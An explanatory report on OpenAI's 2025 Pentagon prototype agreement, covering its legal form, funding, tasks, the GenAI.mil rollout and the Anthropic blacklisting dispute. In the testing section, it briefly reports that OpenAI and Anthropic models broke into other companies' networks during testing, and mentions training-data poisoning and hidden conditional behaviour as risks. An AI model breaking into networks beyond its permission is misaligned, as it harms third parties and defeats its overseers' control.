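# OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract to prototype frontier AI

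## The award, its legal form and the money

In June 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to prototype military uses of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). An amendment of 27 February 2026 expanded the agreement by opening the military's classified networks to OpenAI's services, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which drew on contract papers the outlet had sued to obtain. The amendment came during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, over whether an AI company may limit what the military does with its models.

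The Department of Defense announced the award on 16 June 2025 in its daily contracts list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The recipient was OpenAI Public Sector LLC, the company's arm for government business. The award was a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", number HQ0883-25-9-0012. OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's back-office work. Most of the work would take place around Washington, and the department expected it to finish in July 2026.

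OpenAI's own account, published the same day, had a different emphasis. OpenAI (2025) called the project a "pilot program" to improve the department's "administrative operations", gave health care for service members, the handling of acquisition data and cyber defense as examples, and did not mention warfighting. A day later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* cited a company spokesperson as saying the contract would also involve exploring where OpenAI's tools could "improve military operations".

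### The two parties

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the contract for the Pentagon. The department created the office in 2022 by merging several AI efforts into one hub to supply the armed services with expertise and shared infrastructure. By mid-2025 the office's future was in doubt, and managing a large contract could help it. Senior posts had been vacant since the change of administration, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* reported rumors that the department might cut the office or fold it into another.

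The CDAO had already spent almost 18 months, from mid-2023, studying whether generative AI was reliable enough for military use. In December 2024 the study group, Task Force Lima, concluded that it was, provided there were technical guardrails and procedural precautions. The Marine Corps was warier, telling personnel in guidance from the autumn of 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as Breaking Defense noted.

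OpenAI had been taking on government work for about a year. According to R&D World, it agreed in August 2024 to work with NIST, the federal standards institute, on research and testing, and in January 2025 it announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for federal agencies. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* described a December 2024 partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, to put OpenAI's models into systems that defend against drone attacks. OpenAI was also deploying models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and its partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury.

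On the day of the award, OpenAI brought most of this together as OpenAI for Government and presented the CDAO agreement as the initiative's first partnership. The initiative offered agencies at every level of government its strongest models in secure environments, hands-on support and advance notice of upcoming products. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis". The civilian side grew quickly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, arranged ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). According to GSA, a 27-month successor deal, due to start in October 2026, replaced that price with discounted usage-based pricing. By then more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count.

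### How a prototype agreement works

Most federal purchases are contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for buying. That regulation does not govern other transaction agreements (OTAs). The Pentagon's power to sign OTAs for prototypes comes from section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* reproduces the version current in September 2026, which differs from the text in force at the award only in the spelling of an official's title.

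An official needs a prototype project to use section 4022, but the definition is broad. It covers a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" and even a trial of a business process, so a pilot with an existing chatbot model can qualify, just as a new aircraft can.

The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
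- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

OpenAI appears to have qualified as a nontraditional contractor. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's entry for the agreement, lists "Non-Traditional Significant Participation" and no funding from outside the government. Under section 3014 of title 10, a company of any size is nontraditional if for at least a year it has done no defense work subject to full coverage by the federal cost accounting standards, the bookkeeping rules that bind established arms makers. OpenAI could therefore qualify even though the same entry classes it as a large business and The Express Tribune reported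 that it was raising money at a $300 billion valuation in 2025.

The expected cost determines who must approve. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that the project meets the conditions above and that an OTA is "essential to promoting the success of the prototype project". That official cannot delegate the decision. Above $500 million, the department must also give the congressional defense committees 30 days' written notice, which the $200 million OpenAI award did not require.

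Once an agreement meets these tests, the two sides can negotiate many terms that the acquisition rules would otherwise set, such as rights in data and inventions. HigherGov lists OpenAI as exempt from the cost accounting standards and not required to file a subcontracting plan. Officials must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and the federal rules on procurement ethics still apply. If an agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments, it must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the company's records for up to three years after the last payment. That right is limited or absent for companies with little recent history of government audits, and the department can waive it if it first explains why to Congress.

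Under a "fixed amount" agreement, the government usually pays by milestone. The parties set a price in advance for each piece of work, such as a demonstration or a test report, and the government pays that price on delivery, whatever the company spent. The government commits money in installments, called obligations, up to the agreement's ceiling, and can stop before reaching it.

The largest potential award is a follow-on production contract, which officials may give OpenAI without a new competition if the department chose the company competitively and it completes the prototype. The original request for proposals need not have mentioned a follow-on. For one above $100 million, a senior acquisition official must find that the award is essential to "critical national security objectives" and tell Congress at the time. The contracts list that announced OpenAI's award also included a follow-on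 to another company's prototype. The Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships with civilian crews, as a sole-source purchase under the exception for follow-ons to OTA prototypes.

This arrangement suits a buyer that does not yet know what it wants. To compete an ordinary contract, officials have to describe what they need well enough for companies to bid on it, and in June 2025 neither side could have done that precisely. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined", that the department requires this type of contract to "scope" future partnerships, and that the project's structure allowed for follow-on production. A prototype lets the Pentagon find out cheaply whether a model is useful for a task and drop it if it isn't. The drawback is that companies compete at the start, when the stakes are small and nobody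 can say what the production version will do or cost. The CDAO reduced this problem by making parallel awards to three of OpenAI's rivals within a month, which left it more than one possible supplier.

OTAs are also less visible to the public. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending tracker, because they fall outside the acquisition regulation. The more specialized procurement database that does list them began redirecting visitors to a site that requires a login in late February 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains more generally of "minimal transparency" around AI in warfighting. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the United States has drifted into governing AI through "regulation by contract", an approach she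 calls "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". If she is right, this secrecy matters more, because it also hides the rules that the agreement sets.

### The money and the dates

The department obligated $1,999,998 at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. Nine months later, the total had risen by one dollar to $1,999,999, according to the HigherGov entry last changed on 31 March 2026.

That entry also lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, so it omits the $200 million ceiling in the department's announcement. It places the work in Las Vegas, although its project description gives the location as the National Capital Region. It also cannot include money that the department committed after March 2026 or through other agreements. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was among seven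 companies that signed separate deals in May 2026 to supply GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The entry last changed a month after the amendment for classified networks, so either that amendment brought no new money under this agreement number or the money had not yet been recorded in the database.

In June 2025 Breaking Defense contrasted the award with the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which spread huge headline sums over many years and guarantee only a small fraction of them. It expected OpenAI's contract to be different because the project was due to finish in little more than a year. But the March 2026 figures showed that most of OpenAI's money was not guaranteed either. The government had obligated about $2 million and had not committed itself to the remaining $198 million, so the common description of a "$200 million contract" is a poor guide to what OpenAI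 had secured. The full ceiling equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that the company was reporting at the time of the award, and the obligated sum is about 0.02 percent. OpenAI probably valued the agreement mainly for what might follow it.

By then, a smaller agreement had committed more money to OpenAI. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks, signed a one-year OTA with the company for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a value of $3.5 million, all of it obligated. As Poulson pointed out, that is 75 percent more than the CDAO had committed, yet almost nobody reported it. Poulson also noted that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command. He asked OpenAI what it had done about any real or perceived conflict of interest, but got no answer.

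Accounts of the CDAO agreement's length disagree. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) called it a one-year contract, while The Intercept gives it two years. Both have a basis, because the agreement originally ran from 16 June 2025 to 15 June 2026, close to the announced completion in July 2026, and the parties later extended it to 15 June 2027. HigherGov's summary does not date the extension. A second year may have been part of the plan from early on, because *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) mentioned two-year contracts in mid-July 2025, a day after CDAO (2025) listed OpenAI's award with the three new ones.

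The department called OpenAI's award an other transaction agreement. The agreement is easy to mistake for an indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, under which an agency places orders as needs arise, often with a high ceiling and little money up front. The department used the IDIQ label for other awards on the same day's list, including a $2.18 billion one for aircraft electronics.

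### How the papers became public

For more than a year, the public knew about the agreement mostly from announcements and, from March 2026, a few passages that OpenAI chose to publish. The Intercept sued for the rest under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works through US courts, mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology, helped with the suit. It produced more than 400 pages on the agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept described these documents on 8 September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and LASST has posted them on its website.

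Many of the pages are heavily redacted. As the project expanded, later versions of the agreements added items for the companies to deliver, and the government blacked out the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, the entire section headed "System Oversight" is blacked out. The release is therefore most informative about the original 2025 agreement and least informative about the classified work, where the dispute over limits is sharpest.

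Some of the pages may also not belong to the final agreement. The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of the pages carries a draft mark. But one of them, a version of modification P00003, contains wording on model refusals that OpenAI denies ever accepting. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that version as the signed one, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later told the outlet that it "was not the final version of that document". The lawyer promised to send the correct document but could not say when. The Intercept is not a disinterested party, having sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, which it discloses in its coverage, but the confusion here came from the government.

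## What OpenAI was hired to do

The Pentagon announced in June 2025 that OpenAI would develop prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" work but gave no examples. The CDAO had listed examples the year before for its new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team meant to speed up military use of AI. As DefenseScoop reported, the warfighting uses were command and control, decision support, operational planning, logistics, intelligence, information operations, cyber operations, weapons development and testing, and uncrewed and autonomous systems. The enterprise uses were finance, human resources, supply chains, health care records, legal compliance, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

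Logistics and cyber work are on both lists. A model that reconciles reports of spare parts might do enterprise work for a depot and warfighting work for a commander in the field. The labels therefore depend on who uses the result and are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do.

OpenAI, the CDAO and the contract each describe the work differently. The examples in OpenAI's announcement, such as health care for service members, all fit the enterprise list. A CDAO official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop a day later, wanted OpenAI's talent for workflows "needed to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". The contract papers, as quoted by The Intercept, call for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

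These accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's leaves out the most. The company described only the enterprise half, the official described both halves, and the contract's wording could cover nearly anything the military does. OpenAI's spokesperson named one restriction, that all uses had to follow the company's usage policies, which at the time prohibited use "for the development or use of weapons". That would rule out at least one item on the CDAO's warfighting list.

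The CDAO official also said that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges". In an agentic workflow, an AI model uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with some degree of human direction. While a chatbot can answer a question about a supply report, an agentic workflow might open the report, query a stock database, work out the shortage, draft an order and pass it to a person for approval. This saves more labor than a chatbot does, but an error in an early step can carry through all the later ones.

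### The tasks

The contract papers and the two sides' public statements describe seven kinds of work.

| Task | What OpenAI supplies | What the Pentagon supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and scoping uses | Ideas for where its tools could help | Problems from its own work |
| Sharing information | Briefings on model performance, case studies, projections of future trends, and comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI |
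| Policy exercises | Engineers and policy experts | Staff to take part |
| Risk forecasting | Predictions of dangers from coming models and features | Nothing that the published passages mention |
| Hands-on prototyping | Models and technical staff | Uses to try, and an assessment of the opportunities and risks |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | A custom version of ChatGPT | The portal, a secure environment and security testing |
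| Testing "mission models" | Models for national security uses, with testing and refinement | Presumably the problems to test them on |

Much of this is advice, which makes the agreement unlike an ordinary software purchase. The information-sharing clause, included in all four companies' agreements, lets OpenAI learn about military operations and plans that most suppliers never see. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", in words quoted by The Intercept. The Pentagon would also learn early what the next models could do. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the advice it gives, because it is commenting on a strategy for buying products like its own.

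The policy exercises are "tabletop exercises", in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or decision.

The Intercept reports no measure of success for any of these tasks. Since the government usually pays on delivery, OpenAI may only have to hold a briefing or an exercise to be paid for it. Prototypes need a stricter test, because a successful one can lead to a production contract. The Pentagon has said only that it would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil had a clearer requirement, which was security approval before anyone could use it.

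Two versions of the contract include the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". In the earlier version, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft, The Intercept could read that these are models "designed for national security use cases", to be refined for "national security problem sets". The readable text includes no description of those problems. In the version of 27 February 2026, the government blacked out everything under the heading. OpenAI disputes the earlier version's wording on refusals, but the heading remains in the later version, which suggests that the task stayed in the agreement.

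### Two illustrations

The following examples are invented to show how the tasks could fit together. Neither comes from the contract papers.

As an example of an enterprise use, suppose a Pentagon office wants to know which of its purchasing programs are running late. OpenAI's engineers and the office's analysts first agree on the question. The office then gives OpenAI a test dataset of old program reports and the answers its analysts reached by hand. OpenAI builds a workflow in which the model finds the reports, extracts dates and costs, compares them with the original plan, and drafts a memo that cites a source for every figure. In a risk exercise, the two sides consider what would happen if the model made up a delivery date and nobody noticed. They then compare the model's memos with the analysts' answers, counting the errors and the hours saved. If the results are good enough, the office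 could use the workflow on GenAI.mil, provided the reports are unclassified.

A warfighting use might be helping a military command plan how to resupply ships under threat of attack. The Pentagon would have to brief OpenAI staff with security clearances on the mission and the threat, and the model would have to run on a classified network. The workflow would gather intelligence reports, fuel stock data and weather forecasts, then draft several plans for an officer to choose from. A tabletop exercise could include a false intelligence report to test whether the model relies on it and whether the officer catches the mistake.

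The final comparison is much harder here because there are no known correct answers to check the plans against. The staff can time the drafting, and experienced planners can grade the plans, but nobody can be sure that a plan would work in a real attack. A prototype like this could seem successful because it is fast, even if its plans are worse.

### Engineers in military units

In the amendment of 27 February 2026, which also covers software, OpenAI agreed to place its own engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the AI system. According to The Intercept, the engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings". These include combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or in a field such as cyber), the forces that each armed service provides to those commands, and components in a theater of operations.

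Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had joined a new Army Reserve unit for technology executives a few days before the June 2025 award. The engineers covered by the amendment, however, work in military settings as company employees.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described the company's engineers as "forward-deployed", the software industry's usual term for staff who work at a customer's site. It added that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop", and it counted having OpenAI personnel present as one of the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's staff are therefore expected both to make the system useful to the military and to watch how the military uses it. Engineers on site may well notice things they would miss from a distance. It is unknown whether they can stop a use they object to, because the government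 blacked out the amendment's section on oversight.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published clause supports the claim that they work closely together, since it puts company staff inside operational headquarters. It mentions only support work, not targeting, although combatant commands' work includes planning strikes.

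### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The most visible product of the partnership so far is a custom ChatGPT for office work. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model, and more than a million people used it in the first two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has used since September 2025). On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced that the custom ChatGPT would be added to the portal.

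OpenAI expected staff to use the model to summarize policy documents, draft and review contracting papers, write internal reports and compliance checklists, and help with research and planning. The model would run in government-approved cloud facilities, and OpenAI would not use the Pentagon's data to train its public or commercial models.

In mid-June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that OpenAI hoped to launch in early July, but ChatGPT Mil, as the Pentagon calls it, did not go live until 31 August. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gave no specific reason for the delay, but reported "months of security testing" and quoted a former defense official who called the preparation "arduous".

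That official described what the work involves. Engineers must find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out. The process ended with approval at Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

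The first version offered chat, file handling, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov/FCW that military logisticians could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transport requests. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, could use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Vincent's source at OpenAI gave the more routine example of filling out travel forms.

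Officials on both sides told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. These statements apply to the portal and its unclassified work, not to the classified networks that OpenAI's services may use under the February amendment.

It is also unclear how much of this launch falls under the prototype agreement. The Department of War called it the "adoption phase" of a partnership that began in 2025, and OpenAI said in February that it was building on the CDAO pilot. But OpenAI also signed a separate deal in May 2026 to supply the portal, so the money for the launch may have come from that deal.

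The published usage figures cover the whole portal, so they do not show how many people chose ChatGPT. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Fortune (2026) gave the same rounded figure, out of a workforce of about 3 million, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August. Three weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the earlier total. Use clearly grew after the two new models arrived, but the figures do not show whether the models caused the growth.

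They also do not show whether the tools work well. The Pentagon said in its launch release that ChatGPT Mil "accelerates routine tasks" but gave no figures for time saved or mistakes made. On agentic workflows, the CDAO was teaching sailors at Pacific Fleet to build AI agents by July 2026, before ChatGPT reached the portal. The public record contains much less about what became of the warfighting prototypes.

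### The argument over testing

Critics doubted from the start that the Pentagon was checking the models carefully enough. In the summer of 2025, a reporter asked the CDAO whether anyone had tested the models for military use before the awards to OpenAI and three rivals. A defense official replied that the department would "assess both the opportunities and risks" as part of prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

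Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called this a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that became the CDAO, and thought the public deserved a plain statement about testing. He was happy for staff to experiment, but he wanted to see test results from both the companies and the government before anyone relied on a model for operations, since its errors could end up in intelligence assessments and operational plans. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because the government could then examine the models much more thoroughly. OpenAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about the partnership.

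Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that proper evaluation takes much longer than these awards allowed. She noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. In her view, public test results suggested that the commercial models would not meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

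Khlaaf also objected to waiting until prototyping to assess risk, because experiments can themselves do harm. If a company trains a model further on military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. An attacker could also plant misleading material in web pages used to train models, or hide behavior in a model that appears only under certain conditions. She didn't think office work was safe either, because small errors in routine documents can build up and feed into intelligence or military decisions. The overlap between the enterprise and warfighting lists makes that easy to imagine.

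The Pentagon's reply has some force, because nobody can test whether a model suits a task before choosing the task, and prototypes are built to find that out. This largely answers Shanahan's worry, provided the tests happen before operational use. It does less to answer Khlaaf, because data leaks and tampering are dangers as soon as real military data goes into a model. The Pentagon did put ChatGPT Mil through a long security review, but as the former official described it, the review was about keeping attackers out and containing the model, not measuring how often its answers are wrong.

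Senator Warner's office (2026) criticized the department's January 2026 AI strategy for its "clear disregard" for mechanisms of legal oversight and meaningful testing, but accepted that rapid adoption of commercial AI was a legitimate aim.

When the contract papers came out in September 2026, Khlaaf discussed the risk-forecasting task with The Intercept. She said companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Their forecasts so far, she said, had little evidence behind them and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also said that recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing cast doubt on the companies' fitness to help build safeguards. She wanted independent assessors to do the work.

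The contract's stated reason for asking the companies is that they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, which could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". That is a good reason to ask OpenAI, which knows more about its unreleased models than any outsider does. The break-ins that Khlaaf mentioned also became public because the companies disclosed them, so self-reporting can produce unflattering information. But OpenAI chooses what to look for and what to pass on, and it could gain a follow-on contract. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the Pentagon uses the forecasts in place of its own testing, and the published passages do not make clear whether it does.

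## The parallel awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI

Four weeks after signing with OpenAI, the CDAO made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its announcement of 14 July 2025 listed all four companies, "each with a $200M ceiling". They were to develop agentic workflows "across a variety of mission areas".

OpenAI's entry in the CDAO's July list of "today's awards" refers to its agreement of 16 June, not a second one. The four companies' ceilings therefore add up to $800 million rather than $1 billion.

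The CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", meaning the Pentagon would adapt products that companies already sold. As part of this approach, the office made the four awards, and it was also giving combatant commands and headquarters staff access to commercial models through an Army workspace and building models into the Pentagon's data platforms. One of those platforms was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence.

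### What each side gained

In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued for using several suppliers. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, because the military would have been stuck with it if it had fallen behind. Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Those differences are a reason to choose models by task, but Michael offered no test results, and the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Having several suppliers also gives the Pentagon bargaining power, since it can reject one company's terms and still have a model to use.

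The companies gained publicity as well as an inside view of military needs, and xAI took full advantage of the publicity. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reports that on the day of the announcement xAI launched "Grok for Government", a set of products for federal, state, local and national security customers, and said that every federal agency could now buy its models.

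Google was returning to a kind of work it had once given up. More than 3,000 of its employees had protested Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon project that used Google's software to identify objects in drone footage. Google finished the work but did not seek follow-on contracts, as Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. In 2025, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance and for technologies meant to injure people.

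The military had already been using Anthropic's Claude in various operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

### Comparing the agreements

The released papers show that the four companies agreed to much the same work, including the exchange of information, the policy exercises and the risk forecasts. The Intercept found few differences. Google was to give the Pentagon classified and unclassified briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead seminars on responsible AI. Only OpenAI's papers contain the "System Oversight" section.

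That last difference may mean little. The only amendment for classified networks in the release is OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents. Google and xAI may have accepted similar sections in unreleased documents.

The companies' later paths differed more than their original agreements did.

| Company | Classified networks | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
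| Anthropic | Already in use before the dispute of February 2026; since removed | Not offered |
| Google | Agreement announced by May 2026 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amendment of 27 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| xAI | Deal reported on 23 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 |

The Pentagon had xAI as an alternative for classified work four days before Anthropic's deadline, according to a news report cited in a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren, 2026). The Intercept, however, describes the Pentagon as turning to Anthropic's competitors after the talks with Anthropic failed.

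### The trouble with Grok

xAI's award came in the same month that an update to Grok led it to produce a stream of racist and antisemitic comments. In one of them it called itself "MechaHitler", as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). For a military buyer, the offensive content was only part of the problem. An update had changed how the model behaved, and the same thing could happen to a model that staff had already tested and come to rely on.

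Albon also pointed to the politics of the award. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had spent months in the White House pushing for cuts in federal spending. He then fell out with President Trump, who threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts, but the award expanded Musk's federal business.

Neither the Pentagon nor the White House immediately responded when Axios asked about the award. The Pentagon came closest to answering with its general promise to assess risks during prototyping. That promise is less reassuring for classified work, which the Pentagon opened to Grok seven months later.

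### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026, as part of a new Pentagon AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Such language lets the military use a model in any way the law permits, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. This was a large change from the previous summer, when OpenAI had said that every use under its agreement must follow its usage policies.

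Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon had previously agreed to both bans, according to Warren. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

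The Intercept describes this as a refusal to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks without the two bans. But Claude was already running on classified systems, including through Palantir's software, so the dispute was about the terms on which the military could keep using Claude and expand its use.

The Pentagon objected in principle to a supplier setting limits. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a statement that the Pentagon would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. Amodei replied that the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

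In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) put the Pentagon's case in more practical terms. He argued that if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over some lawful uses, the military cannot be certain what it will be able to do. That worry is real even if the supplier never interferes in an operation, because people can disagree about whether a weapon counts as autonomous or a search counts as mass surveillance.

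Warren pointed out that the Pentagon is not forbidden by any law to use lethal autonomous weapons and that it regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Anthropic's bans would therefore have ruled out some conduct that "any lawful use" allows, so neither side could treat the difference as a matter of wording.

Trope argues that the Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic lapse and bought other models instead of punishing the company. He points to Google, which kept winning other defense work after it left Project Maven. He also argues that the Pentagon had a coherent strategy for negotiating rights in AI systems, set out in an August 2025 guide for its contracting officers, and undermined that strategy with threats and punishment.

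### The blacklisting

About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump announced that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". He wrote in a post that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft maker with a military contract from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

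Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) quotes a defense official who admitted that disentangling Claude from the military's systems would be a "huge pain in the ass". The military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The Intercept cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets, despite the ban.

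Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. The results look contradictory unless the two cases are considered separately.

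A federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as Parloff explains in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the designation while the case continued, and the administration appealed. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on the merits. The government had by then handed over the records meant to justify its actions, and Lin wrote that "[t]he record is slim" in the opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

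Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers. But she found that it had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied the company the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. She also ordered the Pentagon to remove the designation, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

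The other designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three judges there declined to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

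The judges openly disagreed when they heard the case in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao's concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models carefully, but it applies to every frontier model, including the ones replacing Claude, so it does little to justify excluding only Claude.

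On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the law, and that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the law or the Constitution. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the ruling restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Anthropic's August victory therefore did not restore its access to the Pentagon.

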